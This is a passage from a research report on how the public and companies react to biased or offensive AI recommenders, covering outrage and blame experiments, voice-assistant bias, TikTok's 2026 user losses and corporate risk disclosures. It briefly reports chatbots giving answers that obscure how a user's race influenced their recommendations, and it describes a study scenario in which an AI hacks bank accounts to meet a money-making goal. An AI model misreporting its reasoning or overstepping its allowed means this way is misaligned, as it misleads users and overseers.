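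On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated their outrage at the discrimination as 61.1 for the algorithm and 73.4 for the specialist (d = 0.42). They also thought the algorithm was less motivated by prejudice (59.4 versus 74.7). The difference in outrage disappeared once the researchers accounted for perceived prejudice. Their explanation, which is more specific than a lack of agency, is that people get angry at discrimination partly because they think the culprit dislikes the victims, and they find dislike harder to attribute to software.

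The team found the same pattern for race and age discrimination. The effect ranged from d = 0.80 in an experiment on race with 122 people to d = 0.26 in a roughly representative sample of 1,503 British people. The British figure is probably the better estimate for the general public, since small samples can easily exaggerate an effect.

People also consider who built the algorithm. Participants in another experiment rated their outrage from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.85 for a human who discriminated and 5.52 for an algorithm. Outrage at the algorithm rose to 5.83, almost the same as for the human, when participants read that its programmers worked for a company known for its hostility to women, and fell to 4.96 when they read that the company treated women well. A platform that people already consider bigoted might therefore get no leniency.

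Outrage at the company matters more for its reputation than outrage at the act, and the evidence that people are more lenient toward a company that used an algorithm is mixed. Bigman and colleagues found that, before participants learned of any discrimination, they were more outraged at a company that screened applicants with an algorithm (23.6) than at one that used a person (11.4). After they learned of it, the averages were 64.5 for the algorithm and 60.2 for the person, which did not differ significantly. Outrage therefore rose less at the company that used an algorithm, but from a higher starting level.

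A second experiment did find some leniency towards the company. Participants compared two firms that had both discriminated, and on a scale from 0 to 100 their negative judgements averaged 54.4 for the firm that relied on an algorithm and 59.7 for the one that relied on a human. But when the two firms had unusually good records on gender equality, people gave the firm with the algorithm less credit, at 41.9 compared with 50.8. A platform that blames its recommender for bias may therefore also get less credit when its recommendations are fair.

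Participants were most clearly lenient towards a company when they judged its legal liability. In another experiment, 225 men read that rejected female applicants were suing a company for intentional discrimination. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated the company's liability at 49.1 if an algorithm had given women fewer stars and 66.6 if a specialist had (d = 0.61). The lawsuit required proof of intent, and the men's view that the algorithm was less prejudiced than the specialist accounted for most of the difference.

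Even the central claim about prejudice is uncertain. In four studies with 1,252 people, participants thought an algorithm was more motivated by sexism than a human who had done the same thing (Surdel, Bigman and Ferguson, 2022, *People See Algorithms As More Sexist Than Humans*). Yochanan Bigman worked on both projects, but the conference abstract doesn't explain why their results differ.

### Research on chatbots points both ways

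A replication with chatbots would be especially relevant, since recommenders are increasingly conversational. *When Chatbots Cause Trouble*, by Kuanr, Moharana and colleagues, reports three experiments (296, 169 and 176 participants) on failed attempts to book restaurant tables and doctors' appointments. People were more inclined to avoid the brand after a chatbot failed than after a human did. The effect was stronger for a plain chatbot than for a human-like one, and for more critical services. The first two findings contradict Srinivasan and Abi, who found that people were generally lenient towards algorithms, but less so towards human-like ones.

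Differences between the situations may explain part of the contradiction. A customer who needs a doctor's appointment has to deal with the chatbot, and Kuanr and colleagues argue that people feel less able to put things right with a chatbot than with a person, which causes distress. Someone who reads about an error at an investment company has nothing to put right. A reader who receives an insulting alert falls somewhere in between, because she doesn't need anything from the software but the insult is directed at her.

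Like Srinivasan and Abi, other researchers have found that human-like features can hurt the company. The American Marketing Association's *When humanlike chatbots miss the mark in customer service interactions* (2021) describes experiments in which people rated a company lower when a human-like chatbot failed to solve their problem than when a plainer one failed. An experiment with 192 people suggested that the human-like chatbot had raised their expectations. Warning angry customers that the chatbot might not be much help reduced the damage. The effect seems to depend on the customer's mood, because Saïd Business School's *Latest FOMI's study on humanised chatbots* describes it as a problem with customers who are already angry.

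The most directly relevant study of recommenders suggests that people are more lenient when an algorithm is at fault. Huang and Philp (2021), cited by Kuanr and colleagues, found that people were less willing to spread complaints after an AI recommendation system failed them than after a human did. But that study concerned poor service, and people have a much stronger reason to post a screenshot of a racist recommendation than of a dull one.

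Torkestani and Mansouri (2026), in *When the Algorithm Becomes the Brand Crisis*, try to reconcile the conflicting results. They argue that the blame each party receives depends on the incident, since the AI, its developer, the company using it and the user may all have contributed. This is plausible, but they built the theory from earlier research and did not test it in an experiment.

### Where the blame goes

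People who blame the algorithm less may shift that blame to the company. In a YouGov survey of 18,000 consumers in 17 markets, 54% held the company using a chatbot responsible for the accuracy of its information, and 26% held the developer responsible, according to Research Live's *Brands deemed ‘most to blame’ for chatbot errors, study suggests*. Just 3% thought customers were the most responsible. Google and Meta develop much of the software they use, so they would have no outside developer to share the blame with.

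When people have to divide blame precisely, the algorithm's share doesn't always go to the company. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to act as jurors in cases where generative AI had contributed to harm, for example by deleting important data. The jurors divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person using it and the AI itself. About 36% of them assigned some fault to the AI. The researchers then told everyone that an AI cannot legally be at fault and asked them to divide the fault again.

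Three participants had started with identical answers in a case about a leaked manuscript: 10% for the victim, 40% for the company, 35% for the user and 15% for the AI. They revised them in different ways:

- One moved the AI's whole share to the company, which then had 55%.
- Another increased everyone's share in proportion, so the company had 47%.
- The third reduced the company's share to 30% and raised the victim's to 25% and the user's to 45%.

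In 73% of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, the company did not take on all of the AI's share of the blame once the AI was removed. In 27% of the 97, the company received less blame than it would have if everyone's share had grown in proportion. Some people therefore blamed the user or the victim more when the AI was removed.

With a recommender, the user is often also the victim, and people might partly blame them for having clicked on the wrong things. Meta's response to Harrison Dupré's Instagram test encouraged this view by dismissing her account as one created to engage with hateful content.

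Nguyen and colleagues also tested the mind-perception theory. If the theory is right, people who see more agency in AI should blame it more. The correlation between the two was only 0.12, and the uncertainty range included zero. This result is weak evidence against the theory, because the questions about agency concerned AI systems participants used every day, not the ones in the scenarios.

How the AI behaves may matter more than people's general beliefs about it. In an experiment from *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), a user told an AI system to make money, and it did so by hacking bank accounts. Participants blamed the AI more than the user. An AI that selects harmful means to an innocent goal seems much more blameworthy than a program that puts tweets in the wrong order. Fable's language model falls between the two, since the company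 asked for playful text and the model introduced race as the subject.

### How people can avoid algorithms and still forgive companies

Leniency is compatible with algorithm aversion because the experiments measured different things. Dietvorst and colleagues asked people whose forecasts they wanted to bet on, while Srinivasan and Abi asked what people thought of a company. A woman who loses her coins in a vending machine will probably stop using it, but she won't think it is dishonest. If a cashier pockets her change, she may think badly of both the cashier and the shop.

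Who chose the algorithm may also matter. Participants in the forecasting experiments decided whether to use it, whereas in Srinivasan and Abi's scenarios the company had already decided. Srinivasan and Abi suggest that people are more forgiving when they didn't make the choice themselves, but this is a guess, because they didn't vary who made the choice. The company's decision can also count against it. Bigman and colleagues found that people objected to an algorithm screening job applicants before it had done anything wrong.

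Both reactions could occur in the same person. A reader who receives an insulting alert might stop trusting the software to word alerts acceptably and turn them off for good, but still not conclude that the company is racist. If many readers reacted this way, the company's usage figures would fall while its brand survey results hardly changed. If readers blamed the company but had no good alternative to its app, the survey results could worsen while usage held steady.

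### Would today's recommenders get any leniency?

A typical recommender in 2026 learns from data and judges taste, and a growing number also talk with users or write to them in a persona. According to Srinivasan and Abi's results, each of these features should remove the leniency people show a company when an algorithm is at fault, and judging taste might even make people harsher than they would be towards an employee. No experiment has combined the features, so nobody knows whether their effects accumulate.

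Some of Bigman and colleagues' results suggest that leniency is more robust than this. They called the algorithm "self-learning" in their main scenario, and people were still less outraged by it than by a human. In another experiment, describing a hiring algorithm as human-like rather than as a mere tool raised perceived prejudice from 46.4 to 59.8 but left outrage at about 52. Among employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew the most about AI were the most lenient, so leniency doesn't seem to depend on ignorance of how algorithms work.

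But these three results all concern anger at the discrimination itself. Opinions of the company varied with the question asked. Using an algorithm made no significant difference to outrage at the company after the discrimination, made general judgements of it slightly less harsh and reduced its perceived legal liability much more. The algorithms in the last two cases learned from data, so people are sometimes more lenient even when the algorithm learns. But people can clear a company of deliberate prejudice and still think it careless. A platform whose recommender insults someone might face fewer accusations of bigotry than if an employee had written the insult, but its reputation might not suffer any less overall.

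These findings are uncertain because the experiments were artificial. Most participants came from online panels, earned a dollar or two at most, read a few paragraphs, often about an invented company, and gave their opinions immediately. Srinivasan and Abi registered their plans in advance for the admissions experiment but not for the "Chinese virus" or Twitter experiments. Torkestani and Mansouri conclude that the research on AI failures supports claims about immediate blame and trust better than claims about lasting reputation.

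The scenarios also described a single error, and Srinivasan and Abi say they did not study repeated ones. A first error is easier to excuse, but many real ones, such as Facebook's "Primates" prompt, resemble an earlier failure that the public already knows about.

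## Who notices bias, and who loses trust because of it?

People are more likely to notice a bias against their own group, and they seem to lose more trust because of it. In one experiment, a voice assistant's mistakes lowered Black participants' opinion of it but not white participants'. A company that looks only at average satisfaction can easily miss this loss of trust, because the affected users may be a small share of the total.

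The main evidence comes from studies of voice assistants, a prototype that reads facial expressions, and emotional-support chatbots. None of these studies tested a feed or a shop's recommender. The closest substitutes are a master's thesis with a mock Instagram feed and studies of career suggestions and chatbot recommendations.

### The same mistakes, but different reactions

For *Can Voice Assistants Be Microaggressors?* (2023), Wenzel and colleagues recruited 54 Black and 54 white Americans who regularly used voice technology. They told participants they were evaluating a new assistant, but the researchers had scripted the replies and played them over Zoom in a computer-generated voice.

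All participants made the same requests, such as asking for the weather or a restaurant. The researchers randomly assigned half of them to an error-prone assistant, which got 35.7% of its replies wrong, and the other half to a better one, which got one reply wrong (7.1%). When asked for "Hello" by Lionel Richie, the error-prone assistant announced Adele's song of the same name. The researchers based the higher error rate on an earlier test of five companies' speech recognition, which misheard 35% of Black Americans' words and 19% of white Americans'.

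Black participants rated the error-prone assistant 4.46 on average and the better one 5.30, a difference of roughly one standard deviation. White participants rated the error-prone assistant slightly higher (5.06 versus 4.77), but the difference was not statistically significant. Real assistants often make more mistakes with Black users, which alone could explain a lower opinion of them. In this study, both groups encountered the same scripted mistakes, so the Black participants must have reacted to them differently.

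The mistakes also affected how Black participants felt about themselves. Those with the error-prone assistant were more self-conscious and in a less positive mood than those with the better one. They also had lower self-esteem, both as individuals and as members of their social groups. White participants' answers hardly differed between the two assistants on most measures, though the mistakes seemed to lower their individual self-esteem too, by less than for Black participants.

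Wenzel and colleagues explain this with the idea of a microaggression, a small everyday slight that conveys something insulting about a person's race, whether or not anyone intends it. Suppose a white colleague asks a Black woman to repeat herself. One request means little, but if she has heard it many times and knows the stereotype that people like her speak badly, she may start to worry about how she sounds. An assistant that replies "I didn't understand what you said" could set off the same worry. A white user has less reason to connect the failure with his race and might blame the microphone instead.

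The same could be true of recommendations, since someone who didn't know the history behind Facebook's "Primates" prompt might have seen only a silly labelling error.

The experiment was small, with about 27 people for each combination of race and assistant, and it measured reactions immediately after one session. The researchers did not check whether participants believed the assistant was real. Its voice resembled a white woman's, and the researchers don't know whether Black participants would have reacted the same way to a voice that sounded Black. The survey collected opinions of the assistant, so it can't show whether any participants would have stopped relying on it.

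### What the mistakes meant to users

In the diary study *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021) asked 30 African Americans to describe their experiences with voice technology over two weeks, in short videos and written answers. When the software misheard them, 23 felt frustrated, 15 angry and ten anxious.

Some participants drew conclusions about the companies as well as the software. One participant in their late forties thought "ethnic names" had contributed to an error in recognizing a name, and suspected that programmers had entered only common, non-ethnic names or that the companies didn't employ people from varied backgrounds. Recognizing later names correctly might not change this participant's opinion of the companies, because it concerns their hiring rather than the software's accuracy.

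Of the 30 participants, 28 said they changed how they spoke to the software. One young woman said the technology didn't feel inclusive if using it meant altering "how I speak and who I am". The company might not notice this, because she would still count as a regular customer in its usage figures, and its error rate would fall as she learned to avoid her normal way of speaking.

Other users may blame themselves. Five participants attributed errors to how they had spoken, such as speaking too fast. Someone who thinks a failure is her own fault has little reason to complain, even if the software fails far more often for people with her accent.

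Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 1,865 people and selected only participants who already believed that errors happened because of how they spoke. Even in this group, only six said that their race came to mind when an error occurred. Fifteen of 28 agreed that they had to change their speech because the technology didn't understand people of their race, but eight strongly disagreed. Because of how participants were selected, the diaries show what such errors can mean to a user, but not how common these feelings are among African Americans.

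Similar feelings arise with other products. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (2026) cites research by Michel and colleagues on two synthetic voice services, whose users felt unrepresented when the services did not accommodate their way of speaking. A customer might also feel unrepresented if a shop kept recommending make-up too pale for her skin.

### Most people miss a skew until it causes a visible mistake

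Users can only lose trust because of a bias if they think there is one, and many don't notice even a crude bias. For *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025), Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar ran three experiments with 769 people in total. Participants saw a prototype that classified facial expressions, along with examples of the photos that had supposedly trained it. The photos differed between the experiments:

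- In the first, happy faces were mostly white and sad faces mostly Black.
- The second tested missing groups, for example by showing only white people in both categories.
- The third had equal numbers of Black and white participants and five sets of photos. One set paired happiness with white faces and sadness with Black ones, and another reversed this. Two sets showed only white or only Black people, and the fifth had no link between race and emotion.

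Penn State's *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data* describes a study in which researchers asked participants whether an AI system treated every racial group equally. Most noticed no bias in the training photos. They were much more likely to see bias when the system made biased mistakes, such as misreading Black people's expressions while reading white people's correctly. In an earlier experiment with 430 people, the same team found that careful labelling of the training data could raise trust, but not when the system's results were racially biased (Chen and Sundar, 2023).

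Sundar says participants thought the system was simply doing its job of telling happy faces from unhappy ones, so they didn't think about race. He also blames a common belief that machines are objective. Even people who saw the system misread a smiling Black person often dismissed it as a one-time failure, he told Rogers in *PSU study*.

Black participants in the third experiment were more likely than white participants to see a racial bias, but often only when the unhappy faces in the photos were Black. They apparently tended to notice bias when the photos portrayed their own group negatively. If people react to feeds the same way, a feed that leaves out Black creators might draw fewer complaints than one that shows Black people mainly in crime stories.

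Recommender users have even less evidence of bias, because they don't see the training data or anyone else's recommendations. *User Acceptance of Gender Stereotypes in Automated Career Recommendations* (2021) describes a system that suggested three fields of study to each of 202 participants. One version, which took gender into account, suggested computer science and mechanical engineering only to men. A woman whose list included psychology would have had no reason to object, since psychology is a sensible suggestion. She could have discovered the skew only by comparing her list with many other people's.

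Even a fully visible skew can have little effect on average trust. Guo, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Bias on Adoption Through Trust*, asked 437 US adults to use a mock image generator. Each participant picked two occupations from a list that included surgeon, engineer and lawyer, and received four pictures of each. For some participants all eight pictures showed men, and for the rest half showed women. The all-male pictures lowered trust in AI by an estimated 0.08 points on a five-point scale, an effect that was not statistically significant.

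The researchers found a larger drop, of about 0.45 points, among people whose social circles strongly approved of AI and who had not just read an essay about its gender bias. But their predictions about simpler effects had failed, and this result came from an open question about how three factors combined, so it needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. The main analysis adjusted for participants' gender but did not test whether women reacted more strongly than men. The average drop was 0.08 and half the sample were women, so if men had not reacted at all, the drop among women would have been 0.16.

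The mock Instagram feed produced a similar result. Kraag (2025), in *The Algorithmic Shade Room*, randomly assigned 216 people to see a feed of either mostly lighter-skinned people or people with varied skin tones, and measured their trust in the platform before and after. The lighter-skinned feed did not significantly lower trust, while the varied one raised it. Participants may have already expected mostly lighter-skinned people on Instagram, or they may have noticed the skew and not minded it. A few minutes with invented posts can't show what happens to someone who spends years on a feed where few people look like her.

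### When a recommendation seems to guess who the user is

Personalisation can cause the opposite problem, in which a user suspects bias because a recommendation seems to depend on her ethnicity. In *Stereotype or Personalization?*, Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (2024) tested whether chatbots' recommendations depend on the user's race. They sent popular chatbots of the time about 120,000 computer-generated requests for universities or for neighbourhoods in three US cities. Some requests stated the user's race, while others only hinted at it by using a dialect or mentioning something that the chatbots themselves associated with a racial group.

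The researchers then calculated the share of students or residents at each recommended place who were of the user's race. When a request said the user was Black, the chatbots recommended places with a higher share of Black people. A hint about race had a smaller effect in the same direction, and dialect alone had a minimal effect, which was only sometimes statistically significant. In one example of a hint, a student mentioned volunteering for an organisation that mainly serves Black communities. The student hadn't asked the chatbot to consider race, and people of any race can volunteer there.

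The explanations varied too, even when only the dialect of the request changed. Descriptions of universities emphasized part-time work more for Black users and lenient admissions more for Hispanic users. The researchers also asked the chatbots whether the user's race had influenced the recommendations, as a suspicious user might, and the answers tended to obscure its influence.

Removing every hint about race did not make the recommendations suit everyone equally. White users got similar results whether or not they mentioned their race, because the default recommendations resembled the ones for white users. Users of other races had to reveal more about themselves to get recommendations that matched them equally well. A Black user could therefore have reason to complain whether or not a chatbot considers her race.

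Kantharuban and colleagues did not ask people how they felt about the recommendations, but two other studies suggest how people might react. *How Can They Know That?*, an experiment on film, hotel and health recommendations, found that whether people find a recommendation creepy depends partly on how accurate it is and whether the reason for it is unclear. Creepy recommendations can damage trust in the recommender and attitudes towards the brand and platform. Penn State (2022) reports that people trusted a recommender based on the choices of users with similar tastes more than one based on their own past choices or one based on details such as age and gender.

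Neither study tested guesses about ethnicity, but they suggest a shop would be safer explaining a book recommendation by the customer's last three purchases than by her background. That explanation would have to be true, and a recommender can produce stereotypes without storing anyone's ethnicity, as the chatbots did when requests contained hints.

### How closely perceived bias goes with trust

In *Who Trusts AI with Their Emotions?*, Amat-Lefort, Yazan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,343 people in seven countries who had used AI chatbots for emotional support. They developed a scale of perceived bias, including prejudiced assumptions about a user's culture, religion, gender or sexual orientation, and pushing a single view of well-being. A survey can cover many more people than a laboratory experiment, but it is worse at showing causes.

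People who perceived more bias trusted the chatbots less, but the link was weak. A person one standard deviation higher in perceived bias was about 0.11 standard deviations lower in trust, after adjusting for opinions on privacy, personalisation and how human the chatbot seemed. Opinions on privacy had a much stronger link with trust (0.49). Perceived bias was more closely linked to whether people thought the chatbot benefited them (−0.30) than to trust.

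Perceived benefits and trust in turn went with how often people used the chatbots, at 0.476 and 0.348. Multiplying the links along each route gives the indirect link between perceived bias and use:

(−0.297 × 0.476) + (−0.111 × 0.348) ≈ −0.141 − 0.039 = −0.18.

Perceived benefits account for nearly four-fifths of this effect. Someone who thinks a chatbot misunderstands her religion may use it less mainly because she finds its advice unhelpful. If the same is true of recommenders, a survey that measures only trust would miss most of the damage.

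The link with trust was weak on average, but it also differed by region. The estimate was −0.33 in Italy and Spain, but close to zero and not significant in the other two groups of countries (the UK and US, and France, Germany and the Netherlands). Amat-Lefort and colleagues suggest cultural reasons, such as a greater dislike of uncertainty in southern Europe, but did not test them.

The survey can't show that perceived bias reduces trust, because it measured everything at the same time. Someone who already distrusts AI might be quicker to call it biased. The analysis also left out people who had never used AI for emotional support, including any who had avoided it because they expected prejudice. The scale covers assumptions based on culture and religion, but the researchers compared groups only by gender, age, region, education and social status. They could not tell whether members of ethnic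 or religious minorities perceived more bias or reacted to it more strongly.

### How an average can hide a collapse

The following figures are invented. A news app asks its users to rate it from 1 to 7, and the average is 5.3 among both the majority and a minority that makes up 10% of users. The app then sends an alert that insults the minority, whose average falls to 2.3. In the same month the company releases a faster version of the app, and the majority's average rises to 5.6. The new overall average is:

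(0.9 × 5.6) + (0.1 × 2.3) = 5.27.

The minority's rating has fallen by three points, but the overall average has fallen by only 0.03, which the company probably couldn't detect. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 within each group, the average from a random survey of 500 users would typically be wrong by at least 0.05.

The voice-assistant results could produce an even more misleading average. If 10% of users had been Black and 90% white, and each group had rated the assistants as it did in the experiment, the average would have been 4.82 for the better assistant and 5.00 for the error-prone one. The company would have concluded that users preferred the assistant that made five times as many mistakes. The rise among white participants may have been due to chance, but even if their ratings had not changed, the average would have fallen by only about 0.08.

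The news app's company would see the problem if it averaged each group's ratings separately, because its survey of 500 would include about 50 members of the minority, enough to detect a three-point fall. But it would need to know who belongs to the minority, and guessing from names or reading habits could cause the kind of offence it was trying to measure. It could instead ask users and let them decline, or look at how the ratings are spread. If ratings roughly follow a bell curve within each group, the share of users giving a 1 or a 2 would rise from about 1% to about 6%, and the company could see this without knowing anyone's ethnicity.

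Even these checks work only while the insulted users are still there to answer. Suppose half of the minority deletes the app before the next survey and nobody else changes their rating. Of every 100 original users, the 90 in the majority would give an average rating of 5.6 and the five remaining minority users an average of 2.3, so the overall average would be 5.43, which is higher than it was before the insult.

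## Do users leave, and what does it cost the company?

Most people who are angry with a large platform seem to keep using it. After TikTok changed owners in the United States in January 2026, users deleted the app about two and a half times as often as usual, yet the number of daily users fell only briefly, if at all. These figures come from a real recommendation system, but the complaints were about suspected censorship and a broken feed, not offensive recommendations. The financial cost is harder to determine because most of the evidence from annual reports and share prices covers AI failures of every kind, and none of it isolates the cost of an offensive or skewed recommendation.

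### TikTok's new owners and a bad week

In late January 2026, TikTok moved its US business into a new company under majority American ownership. According to The Keyword, the investors included Oracle, Silver Lake and MGX, while TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, kept a minority stake. Winter weather then knocked out a data centre run by Oracle, affecting tens of thousands of servers. Videos loaded slowly or failed to upload, and some creators saw zero views on videos that people had watched. Fortune (2026) describes For You feeds full of what users called "slop".

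Users also found alarming language in the privacy policy that TikTok asked them to accept. It said the app might collect information on "racial or ethnic origin", "sexual orientation" and "citizenship or immigration status". The wording was apparently not new. EMARKETER's *TikTok uninstalls surge 150% after app’s US takeover* notes that an archived version from August 2024 also contained it.

Other users accused TikTok of censoring videos that criticised Donald Trump or US immigration enforcement, or that mentioned Jeffrey Epstein. Some of the new owners had ties to Trump. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, announced a review of whether TikTok was breaking state law by censoring such videos. A spokesperson for the new company blamed only technical problems, according to *TikTok faces app deletions, censorship claims and glitches*, an Associated Press story in the San Mateo Daily Journal.

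Sensor Tower and Similarweb, two outside firms that estimate app use, tracked what users did next. EMARKETER's *TikTok user activity bounces back following errors and uninstalls* gives the Similarweb figures.

| Estimate for the United States | Firm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Daily uninstalls, January 22–26, against the previous 30 days | Sensor Tower | Up 130% |
| Daily uninstalls over about five days, against the previous three months | Sensor Tower | Up nearly 150% |
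| Average daily users, January 22–26 | Sensor Tower | Up 2% |
| Daily users after the ownership change | Similarweb | Down from 92 million to about 88 million |
| Daily users by early February | Similarweb | Back above 90 million |

The two firms disagree about whether daily use fell at all. They use different data, and a five-day average can hide a drop on the worst day. TikTok kept the great majority of its users on either estimate, but the figures cover only about two weeks, so they can't show whether people left later in the year.

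### Why a 150% rise in uninstalls is a small loss

The percentage sounds large because it compares uninstalls with other uninstalls, and few people delete a popular app on any given day. Suppose that 0.1% of TikTok's users normally do so. Over five days the app would lose

5 × 0.1% = 0.5% of its users.

At two and a half times that rate it would lose

5 × 0.25% = 1.25%.

The extra loss is 0.75%, before counting anyone who joined or came back. This assumes a normal rate of 0.1%, but the extra loss would still be only 1.5% if that rate were twice as high.

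A loss this small could still matter to the people who left. If they all belonged to a group that made up 10% of users, that group would have shrunk by 7.5% in five days. Neither firm's published figures break down users by politics or ethnicity, so nobody outside TikTok can check whether this happened.

Deletions probably don't explain the dip that Similarweb recorded either. The fall from 92 million to 88 million is 4.3%, nearly six times the extra loss in the calculation. For deletions alone to cause it, the normal uninstall rate would have to be almost 0.6% a day, which would remove about a sixth of all users every month if nobody replaced them. More likely, most of the missing four million kept the app but didn't open it for a few days while it was working badly.

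They didn't all move to a rival, either. Two new social apps, UpScrolled and Skylight Social, peaked at 138,500 and 81,200 daily users. Even if all of those people had left TikTok, they would account for only about 5% of the dip. Both apps soon shrank, to around 68,000 and 56,300 daily users. Skylight Social had reported 380,000 sign-ups by late January, according to Dataconomy (2026), so most people who created an account weren't using it daily even at the peak.

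### Why nobody can separate the causes

The new owners, the outage, the privacy policy and the accusations of censorship reached US users at almost the same time. No group of users experienced only one of them, so comparing groups can't separate their effects.

The outage also produced apparent evidence of censorship. A creator whose video criticising Trump showed zero views couldn't tell whether the cause was a bug or a decision to hide the video. Ibrahim and Girmay's audit found no sign that TikTok strongly suppressed either political side, but it began in April, so it can't establish what happened in January.

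Dataconomy says the change of ownership did not directly cause the dip in use. Use recovered quickly after Oracle restored service, which fits this view. But a boycott could have been followed by the same recovery, because anger can fade in a week without anyone fixing anything.

Some people may have left only because of the combination of causes. The privacy wording had attracted much less attention under the old owners, and a user who ignored it in 2024 might have found it threatening once she thought the company was close to the government. The power cut might have been only a nuisance in another week. There is no clear way to say how much each cause contributed to a decision like hers.

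TikTok could use its own records to compare people whose uploads failed with similar people whose uploads worked, since the app had the same owners and policy for both groups. If both groups deleted the app equally often, the technical problems probably weren't the main reason people left. A survey of people who left would be less reliable, because censorship is a more satisfying reason to give than a failed upload.

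TikTok's US audience was already shrinking before January 2026, so a further decline later in the year would not prove that January did lasting damage. Apptopia's *TikTok DAU Growth Has Fallen, Churned Users Are Not Going to Competitors* estimates that daily use was lower than a year earlier in every month of 2025. People who stopped using TikTok also spent less time on Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook. They spent more time on television and gambling apps, so they don't seem to have been looking for a fairer feed.

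### Does staying show trust?

TikTok has outlasted a protest before. In January 2025, when a US ban seemed likely, many users joined RedNote, a Chinese social app. RedNote's downloads fell by 91% once TikTok returned to American app stores, but its daily audience was still 25% larger than before TikTok's removal, according to EMARKETER's *TikTok’s comeback crushes RedNote, but creators face uncertainty as ban looms*. EMARKETER analyst Minda Smiley recalled that episode when she told the Associated Press that "what users say and do is often different".

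TikTok itself was briefly unavailable that month. PYMNTS's *TikTok Traffic Ramps Back Up as Creators Look Elsewhere* reports that its traffic fell by 85% and returned to its old level before the end of January. Those users had not chosen to leave, but whatever they did instead evidently did not replace TikTok.

A simple comparison shows how little staying reveals. Someone will keep using an app as long as

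value of the app − harm from its failures > value of the best alternative − cost of switching.

Suppose a woman values TikTok at 8 on some scale of her own and its best rival at 5. If she switched, she would lose her followers and a feed tailored to her taste, which are worth 4 to her, so the net value of switching is 1. She would leave only if an insulting recommendation reduced TikTok's value to her by more than 7. If it reduced the value by 6, she would stay on an app she now liked much less than its rival.

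Friends make an app harder to leave, and no user can change that alone. Ten friends might all prefer to move from TikTok to UpScrolled together, but the first to go would find none of the others there, so all ten stay and look loyal in TikTok's figures. An app that people use mostly alone is easier to leave. Some of Fable's users did quit after its insulting summaries, and they could probably switch to another reading app without their friends having to agree, though members of its book clubs had more to lose.

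People can also withdraw without leaving. Apptopia found that TikTok's daily audience shrank in 2025 while its monthly audience hardly did, which suggests that many people were opening the app less often. It also estimates that many lapsed users eventually came back. A user might turn off alerts, stop posting, or keep watching cooking videos but no longer believe anything the feed shows her about politics, and she would still count as a daily user.

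Staying is better evidence of trust when leaving is easy. For example, a news app could let readers switch between its own ranking and a list of the latest stories with one tap. If most readers kept the ranking after a scandal, habit and friends would explain much less of their choice.

### What companies tell their investors

Bias is a common cause of public controversy about AI. Matthias Holweg, Rupert Younger and Yuni Wen examined 106 AI controversies (Saïd Business School, 2022). Privacy was the main problem in half of the cases, bias in 30% and a lack of explanation in 14%. One of the bias cases was Apple's credit card, which reportedly gave a man a credit limit twenty times his wife's, although her credit score was higher.

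The 30% is a share of controversies, not the chance that a biased system will harm its owner's reputation. The researchers looked only at cases that had already become controversial, so their sample would not include a skewed recommender that nobody noticed or a company that insulted a few users without causing a controversy.

Large US companies increasingly treat AI as a business risk. Companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, must disclose material risks, meaning those that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. PR Newswire's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* (2026) reports that 83% of companies in the S&P 500, an index of large US firms, disclosed AI as a risk in 2025, up from 12% in 2023. An earlier count, The Conference Board's *7 in 10 Big US Companies Report AI Risks in Public Disclosures*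 (2025), put the share at 72%. It found that 38% of companies cited harm to their reputation, and 42 companies mentioned mistakes by AI that deals with consumers, such as inappropriate responses.

But a warning takes little effort to write, and a company that omits one may face a lawsuit. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), which covers more than 7,000 companies, found that many risk statements were generic or gave few details of what the company was doing about the risk. In the United Kingdom, 41.2% of listed companies' annual reports mentioned AI as a risk in 2025, but Jaworski (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, classed the discussion as substantive in only 4.3%. Only seven of 9,821 British reports since 2020 disclosed that AI had caused harm.

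The best test of these warnings is *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which matched 1,901 AI incidents to the involved companies' SEC filings from before and after each incident. For half of the incidents, the company had never named that type of risk. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents.

Companies now disclose the risk of offensive and discriminatory outputs far more often than they used to. Allmendinger and colleagues counted incidents in which discrimination or toxic content caused non-economic harm to a group or to society. Companies failed to disclose this type of risk in 120 of 141 such incidents before 2024, but in only 2 of 62 since then.

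Companies don't seem to add warnings about AI risks in response to their own failures. In 82 cases of discrimination, the company had not warned of that risk beforehand, and in only one did it add the warning to its next filing. Companies began to mention many kinds of AI risk at about the same time, after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Even when a company already had a suitable warning, it usually left the text unchanged after an incident or made only a vague change. If a single incident had cost these companies serious money, they would have had reason to say more about it.

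Skew is much less visible in the filings. Changes to Google's search algorithms reduced traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%, but Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not disclose that type of risk before or after. The outlets lost readers and income, while Alphabet may have lost almost nothing. No company disclosed the risk in any of the 65 incidents that damaged the supply of information in this way. As Allmendinger and colleagues point out, their data can't distinguish a harm that cost the company nothing from one whose cost it failed to disclose. TikTok is missing from the data because its owner does not file with the SEC.

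### What share prices can and can't show

Investors react faster than annual reports, so researchers also look for a fall in the share price after bad news. In an event study, they first estimate how the share would have moved without the news, usually from its normal relationship with the wider market. They then calculate

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

for each day in a short window around the news, and add up the days to get the cumulative abnormal return.

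The doctoral thesis *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) shows what can go wrong without the subtraction. It examines three listed companies and suggests that reports of discrimination might have hurt the share price of two. One was Amazon, whose share price fell 8%, from $93.52 on October 9, 2018 to $85.97 two days later. News had just come out that Amazon had scrapped a recruiting algorithm because it was biased against women.

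But the whole market fell over the same two days, with the S&P 500 losing about 5%. If Amazon's shares typically moved by 1.5% for every 1% move in the market, the market's fall alone would account for a drop of about 7.5%. That leaves roughly half a percentage point for everything else investors had learned about Amazon, which is well within the normal noise of a share price.

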